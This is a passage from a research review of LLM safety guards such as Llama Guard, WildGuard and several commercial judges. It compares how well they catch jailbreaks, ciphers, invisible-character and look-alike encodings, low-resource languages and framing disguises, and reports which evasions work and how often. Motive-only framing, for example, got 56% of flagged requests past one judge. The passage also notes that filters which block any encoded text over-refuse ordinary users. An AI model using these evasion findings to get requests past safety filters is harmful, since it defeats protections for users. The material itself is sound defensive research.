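The Bengali row has the widest gap between the two measures. Llama Guard missed 95.2% of the 315 prompts, but only 4.4% produced a harmful answer, exactly as many as with no guard. The guard therefore contributed nothing to the low attack success rate, which came from Llama-3-8B declining, or failing, to give harmful answers. A chat model that reads Bengali better might answer more of the missed prompts harmfully. Wang and colleagues did not run the English versions of the same requests, so the results don't show how much of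 the miss rate is due to the language. Prompt Guard missed all 315 prompts, and GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons step by step before its verdict, missed 34.9%.

Some of the collected jailbreaks in Young's test may have contained no request. The 1,000 prompts in the first row should each contain one, because Wang and colleagues drew them from a set that combines collected jailbreaks with forbidden questions. Llama Guard still missed more than half of them, while WildGuard missed 3.3%. WildGuard's training data included jailbreaks, which may account for part of its lead. Its miss rate rose to 50% on DrAttack, which breaks the request into harmless-looking pieces.

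The same row also suggests that the guard and the chat model tend to fail on the same prompts. Llama Guard flagged 44% of the collected jailbreaks, but harmful answers fell by only about a fifth, from 78 to 62 per thousand. If the two models' failures were independent, harmful answers should have fallen to about 44 per thousand. This calculation is rough, since the chat model may not answer the same way twice, but it implies that multiplying the guard's miss rate by the chat model's failure rate could underestimate how often the combined system fails.

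Xin and colleagues also count how often some attacks on Mistral-7B, a much more compliant model, both evade the guard and get a harmful answer. ReNeLLM got harmful answers in 85% of attempts. If the moderation service had blocked the prompts it flagged, 53% of attempts would still have ended in a harmful answer, compared with 10% for Llama Guard and 2% for o3. On this model, prompts that a guard missed usually did get harmful answers, and a better guard would have prevented far more of them.

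CodeChameleon, the cipher that hides requests best, is also most effective against the strongest chat models in the study. It got harmful answers from Vicuna-7B in 12% of attempts, from GPT-4 Turbo in 54%, and from GPT-4o in 71%. A weak model can't do much with an encrypted request, so a guard's failure to catch the cipher matters more as the model behind it improves.

### Checking the reply

With GPT-4o as the chat model, Llama Guard flagged the replies to the cipher more often than the prompts, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. Xin and colleagues report that it flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the replies, and that 13% of attempts got past both checks. The moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the replies, and 41% of attempts got past both.

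With Llama-2-7B, the moderation service flagged only 19% of the replies to the cipher, and 81% of attempts passed both checks. But GPT-4 judged only 19% of the replies harmful, so harmless replies must account for at least 62 of those 81 percentage points. The paper's pass rates therefore exaggerate the danger most for the chat models that refuse most often.

Wang and colleagues' results have the opposite problem. For guards that read replies, the miss rate equals the attack success rate in every column, so attempts that drew harmless replies count as successes for the guard. Llama Guard's miss rate on the collected jailbreaks appears to fall from 56.3% when it reads the prompt to 6.1% when it reads the reply, but only 7.8% of these prompts produced harmful replies. Llama Guard caught roughly a fifth of those replies, while WildGuard caught about three-quarters, for a miss rate of 2.0%.

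In this study, checking prompts and checking replies reduced harm by similar amounts. Averaged over the nine attacks, the attack success rate was 14.3% with WildGuard on prompts and 15.8% with WildGuard on replies, against 23.7% with no guard. Checking replies did produce fewer false positives. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, WildGuard's false positive rate was above 10% when it read the prompt and below 5% when it read the reply.

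A guard on the reply adds delay because it has to wait until the chat model has finished. Neither version helped much against X-Teaming, which spreads a request over a conversation and adapts as it goes. With WildGuard on the replies, X-Teaming succeeded in 95% of attempts.

### Current models as judges

The guards above date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues tested five recent general-purpose models as judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM-5. They also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities for developer-defined questions instead of writing text. All six judges answered the same questions about 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They assessed whether each message was a jailbreak attempt, sought help with physical harm or crime, asked for medical advice, or hinted at self-harm, and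 how severe the harm would be if the assistant complied. A fixed rule then turned the answers into a decision to pass the message, block it, send it for human review, or offer support.

Anything other than a pass counts as flagged. Li and colleagues calculate their success rate only over the requests that each judge flagged in plain form (79 to 89 per judge), so it measures how often disguising a request gets it past a judge that had flagged it.

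| Disguise | Evasion rate, Jev | Evasion rate, the five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification (a researcher's credentials, a character in a novel, an educational purpose) | at most 1% | at most 6% |
| Note telling the judge to approve the message | at most 1% | at most 6% |
| Forged record of an earlier safety check | 0% | at most 9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 8–14% | 8–14% |
| Padding with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text | 0–5% | 0–5% |
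| Asking for a high-level outline, calling it a thought experiment, or claiming trivial stakes | 0% | at most 8% |
| Asking only about motives | 9% | 15–56% |

The first row shows that attributing the request to a character in a novel got almost nothing past any judge. This disguise used a single layer of fiction and quoted the request in full, so the result is little evidence about a long story that never states the request directly. None of the disguises used a persona without rules. The closest evidence on such personas in these three studies is the row of collected jailbreaks from Wang and colleagues.

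Encoding had a modest effect on Jev. Replacing letters with digits got 9% of the requests it had flagged through, and a standard computer encoding got 10%. Jev was the only judge that let none through when they were written with look-alike letters.

The result for Chinese nearly came out differently. In the first run, the model doing the translation silently refused 43% of the requests. Jev's evasion rate was 8% and the other judges' rates were 23% to 38%, which looked like a clear advantage for Jev. When Li and colleagues had every request properly translated, the gap disappeared. Presumably the judges had been passing refusals, which contain nothing harmful, and each pass had counted as a successful attack. Any study that generates its disguises with a safety-trained model could make the same mistake. (Chinese is also a language with plenty of training text, so these rates don't tell us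 about low-resource languages.)

The padding result is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues tested padding only on clear-cut requests. They expected padding to matter most for requests near the threshold and tried to collect some, but the ones they chose turned out to be further from the threshold than the others.

### How often the judges change their own answers

An evasion rate of 5% means little if the judge would also change 5% of its verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. To measure this, Li and colleagues sent each plain prompt two more times and counted how often the decision changed.

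| Judge | Direct harmful requests flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Decisions changed on resending | Evasion rate, motives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% | 15% |

Most of the small effects on the five language models are therefore no bigger than the models' ordinary inconsistency. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 6% effect for a claimed researcher is below its 7.5% inconsistency rate. Li and colleagues selected requests that Astra had flagged once, and an inconsistent judge will pass a few of those the second time even without a disguise. They call the effect small but real because its confidence interval, 1% to 13%, excludes zero, but this selection could produce an effect above zero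 even if the disguise did nothing.

The best baseline would be the share of flagged harmful requests that pass when sent again unchanged, which the paper doesn't report. The 7.5% is an imperfect substitute because it covers harmless prompts as well as harmful ones and counts changes that the evasion rate ignores, such as a block becoming a review. The missing baseline hardly matters for the motives disguise, where 56% is far above any plausible noise.

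The older guards, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, can't answer the set of questions, so Li and colleagues tested neither on these disguises. They did test Llama Guard 3 on 100 phishing emails, and it flagged 52. Adding one sentence claiming that the email was a training example made it miss 62% of those 52. With the same sentence added, the language models missed 0% to 28% of the emails they had flagged, and Jev missed none. Llama Guard 3 always gave the same answer to the same email, so inconsistency can't explain the change.

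Forged records of an earlier check never worked against Jev on harmful requests, but the most effective ones got 19% to 29% of flagged phishing emails past it. Phishing detection is quite different from what Llama Guard's developers trained it for, so its 62% shouldn't be read as an evasion rate for harmful requests.

### Is the 56% an error?

The disguise that got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra adds a sentence before the harmful request, which is left unchanged. The sentence asks only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing, and says the answer is for a slide on recognising warning signs. Li and colleagues then tested the two parts separately. The teaching purpose alone got at most 6% of requests past any judge. The request for an explanation of motives alone got 56% past Astra, 57% past GPT-5.6 Sol, and 32% to 55% past the GLM models. Jev let through none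 of the requests with either part alone, and 9% with both.

Li and colleagues point out that a judge that passes such a message may be right. The message is no longer a request for instructions on how to do the harmful thing, and explaining why people do it would cause little harm. They also ask the judge whether the message is a request for help with harm and how bad it would be if the assistant complied, which favours a pass. A judge that answers these questions literally should let many of the messages through. On this reading, Jev's low evasion rate comes partly from the same tendency that makes it flag 27% of harmless prompts. If a benchmark labelled each disguised prompt by the request it now contains, many of the 56% would drop out of the count.

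However, the full harmful request is still in the message, and a chat model might answer it despite the sentence in front, especially if the model gives more weight to the specific request than to the framing. The guard's job is to protect that model, so what the model would do matters more than what the message literally asks for.

The variants that asked for a high-level outline or called the request a thought experiment evaded the judges at most 8% of the time, so the judges were not passing everything with a mild framing. They seem to have distinguished between asking why and asking how, as a careful human reviewer would.

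Most of these passes are probably correct verdicts, but Li and colleagues did not collect the assistant's answers, so this is a guess about what they would contain. A follow-up experiment could test it by sending several chat models the 44 or so messages that Astra passed and counting the replies that explain a method as well as a motive.

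## Encoded text measured inside two guard models

A guard that passes an encoded request as safe may have had a reading failure, meaning it never represented the harmful content because it couldn't interpret the characters, or an enforcement failure, meaning it represented the content and still returned "safe". Both lower recall, so counting blocked prompts doesn't show which one occurred.

The two failures need different repairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that more training on verdicts won't fix a reading failure, because the guard's internal activity contains nothing a better decision rule could use. The text has to be turned back into plain language first. In an enforcement failure, the guard's internal activity already contains the content, and better safety training could connect it to the verdict. Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two failures by comparing a guard's verdict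 with its internal activity on the same prompt.

### What the two guards blocked

The experiment tested WildGuard and the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each guard received every request in plain text and in 19 encodings. Twelve of the encodings are ciphers or computer encodings that replace every character, two reverse the order of the characters or words, and five use look-alike, decorated or invisible characters. A fixed sentence before each encoded request named the encoding but did not ask the guard to decode the text.

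The table gives the number of prompts blocked out of 100. The paper reports some of these rates only as gaps between harmful and harmless prompts, so the plain-text figures for harmful prompts and most of the figures for harmless prompts are calculated from those gaps.

| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
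| Plain text | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Twelve ciphers and computer encodings | 0 to 2 | – | 0 | – |
| Characters in reverse order | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 73 | 29 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible characters among the letters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Wide letters | 85 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters with added marks | 79 | 42 | 25 | 5 |
| Text made only of invisible characters | 0 | – | 0 | – |

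Almost all requests written in cipher evaded both guards, while most of the surface changes got only some requests past them. Inserting invisible characters among the letters gave evasion rates of 15% to 17% for Llama Guard and 28% to 29% for WildGuard.

When requests were written in wide letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the harmful ones and WildGuard blocked none. Llama Guard's result is less impressive because it also blocked 53 of the harmless requests in the same lettering, compared with 23 in plain text. WildGuard's result could be either kind of failure.

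### How the probe works

As a guard processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Zhang and colleagues chose weights so that the score separated harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied the same weights to the encoded versions.

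They tested the encoded text with the probe trained on plain text because a new probe could have succeeded by picking up any difference between the two sets of prompts, including ones unrelated to meaning. If the weights learned from plain text still separate encoded requests, it is more likely that the guard has turned the encoded text back into something like the original content.

They applied the probe at each of the guard's 32 layers and at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. They kept the combination with the highest AUC out of these 64. The verdict came from the same pass through the model, so the method needs no second model to judge the results.

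To sort individual prompts, they counted a harmful request as read if its probe score was higher than those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding. A request that was read but not blocked is an enforcement failure, and one that was neither read nor blocked is a reading failure. A request that was blocked without being read would suggest that the guard reacts to how encoded text looks. When they couldn't trust the probe on an encoding, they labeled that encoding unmeasured instead of assuming that the guard had read nothing.

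### How the controls shrank the finding

Researchers usually check a probe by shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and seeing whether the real labels give a better score. By this test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. The paper could have reported that both guards understand most ciphers and let nearly every encoded request through. The most striking result was for a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Llama Guard appeared to read 77 of the 100 harmful requests and blocked none.

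The guards only give verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues then asked chat models that share the guards' underlying models to write out the decoded text. Llama-3.1-8B never decoded that Caesar cipher, so Llama Guard probably couldn't either. Llama-3.1-8B and WildGuard's counterpart, Mistral-7B, can't decode most of the 19 encodings, so most of those that passed the shuffling test must have been false findings.

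| Encodings on which the probe passed | Llama Guard 3 | Of these, never decoded by Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | Of these, never decoded by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Shuffled labels, matched for length | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Control floor added | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Item holdout added | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The length-matched null controls for prompt length, because the harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. This difference survives every encoding, so a probe that only detected longer prompts would still beat randomly shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, which removed 11 of Llama Guard's 17 encodings and five of WildGuard's 12.

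The control floor is based on how well the probe does when there is probably nothing to read. It is two standard deviations above the probe's average AUC on the encodings that the related chat model never decoded. An encoding counted as measured only if the probe's AUC on it was above the floor. The zeros in the last two rows of the table are not an independent success, because the encodings used to set the floor are the same ones that the chat model couldn't decode.

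The encoded test used the same 200 requests that the probe was fitted on in plain text, so the probe could score well by recognising particular requests rather than detecting harm in general. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on half of the plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. For look-alike letters in Llama Guard, the AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. A probe fitted and tested on separate plain-text requests reached 0.935, so the guard seems to keep much of the content when the letters change.

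The control floor could not have revealed this problem. Prior exposure to a request raised AUC by 0.15 to 0.24 on the surface changes, but by almost nothing on the unreadable encodings used to calculate the floor. If the guard retains nothing of a request, the probe cannot recognise it.

Wide letters came off Llama Guard's list after the holdout test, where their AUC was 0.706 against a floor of 0.707. Their AUC also varied from 0.63 to 0.79 across the splits and was lower than the AUC for the Caesar cipher that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode. The 0.001 shortfall alone would be a poor reason to drop the result.

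The last control, the wrapper arm, tests whether the sentence that announces the encoding could cause block verdicts by itself. Zhang and colleagues put plain requests behind the same sentence and required a guard to block more encoded harmful requests than plain harmless ones. WildGuard failed on letters with added marks, where it blocked 25 encoded harmful requests but 44 plain harmless ones. That left three encodings for each guard.

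This exclusion is debatable. WildGuard blocks 45 of the same harmless requests without the sentence, so the sentence doesn't cause the blocks. With the marks added, it blocked 25 harmful requests and only 5 harmless ones, so it still partly distinguished between them. An enforcement failure would also produce a low block rate on harmful requests, and this encoding had the largest count left, with 56 requests per 100 apparently read but not blocked. A better reason for leaving it out is that its AUC was only 0.004 above the floor.

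### How many requests were read but not blocked

One of the three remaining encodings reverses the word order but leaves each word intact, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control. The ranges in the table show how much the count varied across the random splits.

| Guard | Encoding | Harmful requests missed, of 100 | Read but not blocked | Same count without the item holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
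| Llama Guard 3 | Look-alike letters | 8 | 3.3 (0 to 8) | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Invisible characters among the letters | 17 | 8.1 (2 to 16) | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Words in reverse order | 35 | 5.0 (0 to 14) | 8 |
| WildGuard | Look-alike letters | 25 | 4.1 (0 to 10) | 23 |
| WildGuard | Invisible characters among the letters | 29 | 6.8 (2 to 14) | 23 |
| WildGuard | Words in reverse order | 27 | 2.7 (0 to 8) | 9 |

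Only the counts for invisible characters have ranges that exclude zero. Those counts are about 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 per 100 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues treat them as lower bounds because a probe tends to miss some requests that it wasn't trained on but that the guard did read.

These counts may be too high, though, because the cutoff for "read" is set so that about a quarter of the harmless requests score above it. If the missed harmful requests had probe scores like those of harmless ones, about a quarter of them would still count as read. That would be 7 of WildGuard's 29 missed requests, which is what Zhang and colleagues found, and 4 of Llama Guard's 17, where they found 8. Stricter cutoffs lowered every count, though none to zero, but the evidence for enforcement failure is clearly better for Llama Guard than for WildGuard.

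The AUCs are better evidence that both guards read something in the encoded text. For invisible characters, the AUC was about 0.77 in both guards, against floors of 0.71 and 0.66. But this is an average over all the requests, including the many that the guards correctly blocked, so it doesn't show that the guards read the requests they missed.

The measurements also can't show that the content could have affected the verdict. Testing this would require removing the direction that the probe found from the guard's activity and seeing whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues describe this as their next experiment.

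They found little sign that either guard blocks text just for looking encoded. In the six rows above, the guards blocked at most 1 request per 100 without reading it. That figure uses a generous cutoff, which counts half of the harmless requests as read, and a probe trained on every request. With the stricter cutoff and the item holdout, it rises to between 7 and 26 per 100. The ciphers are simpler evidence, because they look the least like ordinary text and the guards blocked almost none of them.

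### A second gap between activity and verdict

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, found a similar gap when they tested whether guards notice that an AI agent's call to a software tool is unsafe in its context. They used pairs of records with identical messages and final actions, changing only the tool's description. Three guards' verdict scores picked out the unsafe record no better than chance, while a direction in the guards' internal activity did so with up to 94% accuracy. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, the accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction wasn't simply detecting the edit.

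The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last layer, where a guard produces its verdict. These results didn't involve encoded text, but they make it more plausible that a guard can represent something its verdict doesn't reflect.

One remedy is to train a classifier directly on the internal activity. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that combines signals from several layers. They report that it substantially outperforms open guards with 250 times fewer trained parameters, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it has no results on encoded prompts. Jiao and Anderson's detector for agents averaged 86.2 in macro-F1 (an F1 score averaged over the safe and unsafe classes), against 62.3 for the best open guard. When they left each test set out of training, the lead shrank to 65.7 against 61.1. Much of the benefit seems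 to come from training on similar data, so a detector like this would probably need training examples of a disguise to catch it reliably.

### Why the ciphers stay unmeasured

Zhang and colleagues don't call the cipher results reading failures, even though the guards blocked almost nothing and the probe found nothing distinguishable from noise. The probe can only find content that a weighted sum can recover, and they applied it at only two positions. A guard might represent a decoded request in a more complicated form or spread it over several tokens.

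They set the floor by assuming that the guards read nothing in the encodings that the related chat models can't decode, so it would be circular for them to report reading failures on those encodings.

For most of the ciphers, the most likely explanation is still that the guards can't read them. Fine-tuning a model to write "safe" or "unsafe" is unlikely to teach it to decode a cipher it couldn't decode before. But this inference is based on the chat models' abilities, not on measurements inside the guards.

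### When a missed cipher leads to harm

A cipher that the guard can't decode is only dangerous if the chat model can. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested this on five small chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters). A language model wrote 300 harmful requests, and Maddula put each into six altered forms. Another language model sorted the replies, separating refusals from cases where the chat model had misunderstood the request.

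| Form of the request | Harmful replies | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 0.27% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 6.33% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.40% | 36.47% |
| Base64 (a standard computer encoding) | 0.13% | 65.60% |

Of the 1,500 replies to Base64 prompts, 2 were harmful. The models often wrote that they had decoded the text, then answered a different question. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce in response to an encoded request about attacking a database. A test that counted only harmful replies would have made these models look safer on Base64 than on plain text.

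Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful replies, so the averages mostly describe one compliant model. The share of misunderstood replies may also be too high, because the sorting model chose that label more often than a human annotator did. Neither problem changes the main contrast. Of the 343 plain requests that got a harmful reply, 240 still got one after invisible characters were added, but none did when encoded in Base64.

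The ciphers that get past the guard models nearly every time do little harm when used against small chat models. Invisible characters are more of a problem, because Llama Guard missed 17 of 100 harmful requests written with them, WildGuard missed 29, and the chat models understood these requests almost as well as plain text.

Larger models can decode more. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five chat models from 2024 to decrypt texts and scored how closely the results matched the originals, from 0 to 1. On harmless texts in a Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and GPT-4o scored 0.96, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. None of the five could decode the harder ciphers. Xin and colleagues also found that stronger models were more vulnerable to the cipher attack they tested.

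Maskey and colleagues then added Llama Guard to GPT-4o and tested it on four simple ciphers, one of which GPT-4o can't decode at all. Across the four, GPT-4o decoded 42% of the harmful requests exactly with no guard and 41% with Llama Guard checking the prompts. When Llama Guard checked the decoded replies instead, the share fell to 5%, and GPT-4o decoded harmless texts as well as before.

Maskey and colleagues count these blocks as over-refusal, however, because the task was only to decrypt, and writing out a harmful question doesn't help anyone do harm. When the encrypted text contained the opening of a harmful answer, the share decoded fell from 47% to 12%. The guard on the replies therefore let through more harmful answers than harmful questions, when it should have done the opposite.

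A filter that blocks any text to which a language model assigns low probability cut the exact decoding of harmless Caesar texts from 90% to 10% but had no effect on Morse code. Blocking whatever looks encoded therefore gets in the way of users who have an ordinary reason to send it, and it still misses some encodings.

Guards that are much weaker than the models they protect also face a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper constructs these models for the proof.

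### Decoding the prompt before classifying it

The most direct repair for a reading failure is to decode the prompt and give the guard the result. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built a system that does this in front of Llama Guard 3. It first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, and if so, the system translates it into English with Google's translation service. Otherwise it tries each possible shift of a Caesar cipher and stops when the detector recognises English. (An ordinary English prompt passes at the first try, with no shift.)

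They also fine-tuned Llama Guard on jailbreak prompts, changing only about 0.05% of its parameters. For testing, they applied ten jailbreak attacks to each of 1,879 harmful requests. The attacks included personas, nested fiction, and the three encodings and translations above. Llama Guard's recall was 81.64% on the plain requests and 57.48% on the disguised ones.

| Disguise | Recall, Llama Guard 3 | Recall, DecipherGuard |
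|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten attacks | 57.48% | 94.05% |

(The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 92.09%.)

Yang and colleagues don't state a false positive rate. They report a combined score, the geometric mean of recall $R$ and the share of harmless prompts that pass, so that with a false positive rate $F$ the score is

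$$G = \sqrt{R\,(1-F)}.$$

Solving for $F$ gives $F = 1 - G^2/R$. For the full system, $G$ is 96.44% and $R$ is 94.05%, so $F$ is about 1.1%. The same calculation works for the versions with one part removed:

| Version | Recall, all ten attacks | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding only | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning only | 92.31% | 0.9% |
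| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

Yang and colleagues write that their system reduces false alarms, but judging by these figures, it raised them from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, which is still low. The fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the increase, and decoding alone seems to have added no false alarms.

Decoding alone also did about as well as it could, adding 18.6 points to overall recall. If the whole gain came from the three disguises that the system can undo, their average recall rose from 13% to about 75%, close to the 82% that Llama Guard achieves on plain requests. We would expect this if the guard had missed these disguised requests because it could not decipher them.

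The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu make up 30% of the disguised prompts, and the version with no decoding step missed only 7.7% of all prompts, so it must have flagged at least 74% of the prompts in those three disguises. Yang and colleagues had trained it on 940 jailbreak prompts, all labeled "unsafe". A guard trained this way could learn to treat Base64 itself as unsafe without decoding it.

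That would also complicate Zhang and colleagues' argument that training on verdicts can't repair a reading failure. Such training apparently can raise recall, but possibly by teaching the guard to flag the encoding. Checking this would require measuring how often the tuned guard blocks harmless text in the same encodings, which Yang and colleagues didn't do. All 2,000 of their harmless prompts were ordinary plain-text instructions, so the 1.1% doesn't apply to a programmer pasting in a harmless Base64 string or someone asking a harmless question in Zulu.

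The high recall may not carry over to new attacks either. The training and test prompts came from the same ten attacks, so the fine-tuned guard had already seen the templates it was tested on. The decoding step is similarly limited, since it would undo only four of the twelve ciphers and computer encodings that Zhang and colleagues used. Each extra decoder also takes time. The decoding step added 37.7 milliseconds to the guard's 333, and trying the Caesar shifts took 37 of them.

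## Tests across languages

Most people who write in a low-resource language aren't disguising anything, unlike people who write in a cipher. If a guard misses harmful requests in Zulu, attackers can exploit the gap by translating their requests, and ordinary Zulu speakers also get less protection. Llama Guard 3 had such a gap in Yang and colleagues' Zulu test.

Most of this research is about chat models. On average, recent large chat models are about as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but most guards still do worse outside English.

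### Guards in 13 language settings

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 guards in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, none of which is a low-resource language. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract safety rules from 17 laws and policy documents, then generated rule-breaking prompts and harmless counterparts directly in each language.

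The researchers started with plain prompts, then reworded them as professional or bureaucratic inquiries with local context. The "attack-enhanced" prompts are the reworded versions plus a suffix that an automatic search optimised to get past guards. These prompts are all harmful, so the accuracy reported for them is the same as recall. The table gives percentages for some of the guards and for BabelGuard, which the researchers built.

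| Guard | Plain: recall | Plain: false positives | Reworded: recall | Reworded: false positives | Attack-enhanced: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 | 43 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 | 8 |
| Nemotron-8B | 59 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 | 44 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
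| Llama Guard 4 | 30 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| OpenAI moderation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99 | 6 | 97 | 19 | 92 |

These figures pool all the languages, so they reflect the effect of wording more than the effect of language. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 44% to 4% when the same kind of request was worded as an official inquiry. Adding the suffix then cut gpt-oss-safeguard's recall from 72% to 43%, which implies an evasion rate of at least 40% if the suffixes were added to the same prompts. Most of the other guards already had low recall before the suffix was added. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged a little under half of all prompts, harmful or not, so its 44% recall on the attack-enhanced prompts doesn't show that it can detect harmful ones.

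Recall on plain prompts is low partly because the test and the classifiers define unsafe content differently. OpenAI's moderation service caught 1% of these prompts, although it flagged 77% of direct harmful requests in the tests by Xin and colleagues. Some of the test's rules cover how companies develop and deploy AI, and a general moderation service has no category for that. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard-7B received the relevant rule with each prompt. BabelGuard was also trained on 31,000 examples from the same source as the test. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so some "misses" may be prompts that many people would call safe.

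### Guards in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards and seven general models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers, and GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant follows the policy and another in which it breaks it, and Google Translate translated everything into the African languages. The guards had to judge the assistant's replies, so this tests the effect of language without any disguise.

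| Guard | Everything in English (F1) | African conversation, English policy (F1) | Both in the African language (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| DynaGuard | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| CultureGuard | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| PolyGuard | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
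| NeMoGuard | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |

Qwen-3.1 32B, a general model, had the highest English score in the study, 98.56, but scored 73.31 when everything was in the African language. DeepSeek-3.1, also a general model, scored highest in that condition, at 80.59.

F1 mixes recall with false positives, but it is possible to work out a minimum recall. If the test has equal numbers of compliant and violating conversations, as its design suggests, then a guard with recall $R$ and false positive rate $f$ scores

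$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R+f}.$$

Recall is therefore at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$, the value it would have with no false positives. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, this minimum falls from 95% in English to 64% when everything is in the African language. For Llama Guard 3, it falls from 34% to 23%.

The same formula gives 66.7 for a guard that flags every conversation, almost the same as CultureGuard's 67.00. Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard missed violations most often in English, so its drop from 86.76 must come from false alarms. It must have flagged at least half of the compliant conversations in African languages. Judged by recall alone, it would seem to work better in those languages than in English.

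Accuracy also varied between languages. With English policies, the average error rate was 19% in Swahili and 41% in Ewe, where guessing would give 50%. With translated policies, it was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, although the Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test items. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard and six of the seven general models did better when the policy stayed in English.

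### Recall in individual languages

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests its guard on replies from the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, after training it on a separate multilingual dataset. The guard missed 4.6% of the harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi, its worst language, though Hindi isn't short of text by most standards. Over all 17 languages, it missed 360 of roughly 4,800 harmful replies, or about 7.5%. The miss rate in Hindi was about three times this average, so an average alone can leave out large differences between languages.

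Zhao and colleagues also ran their 11 guards on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.63, Qwen3Guard-8B 0.77 and Nemotron-8B 0.85. If the test included no harmless prompts, precision was 100%, and these scores mean the guards caught 46%, 63% and 74% of the harmful requests.

### Can training in a few languages cover the rest?

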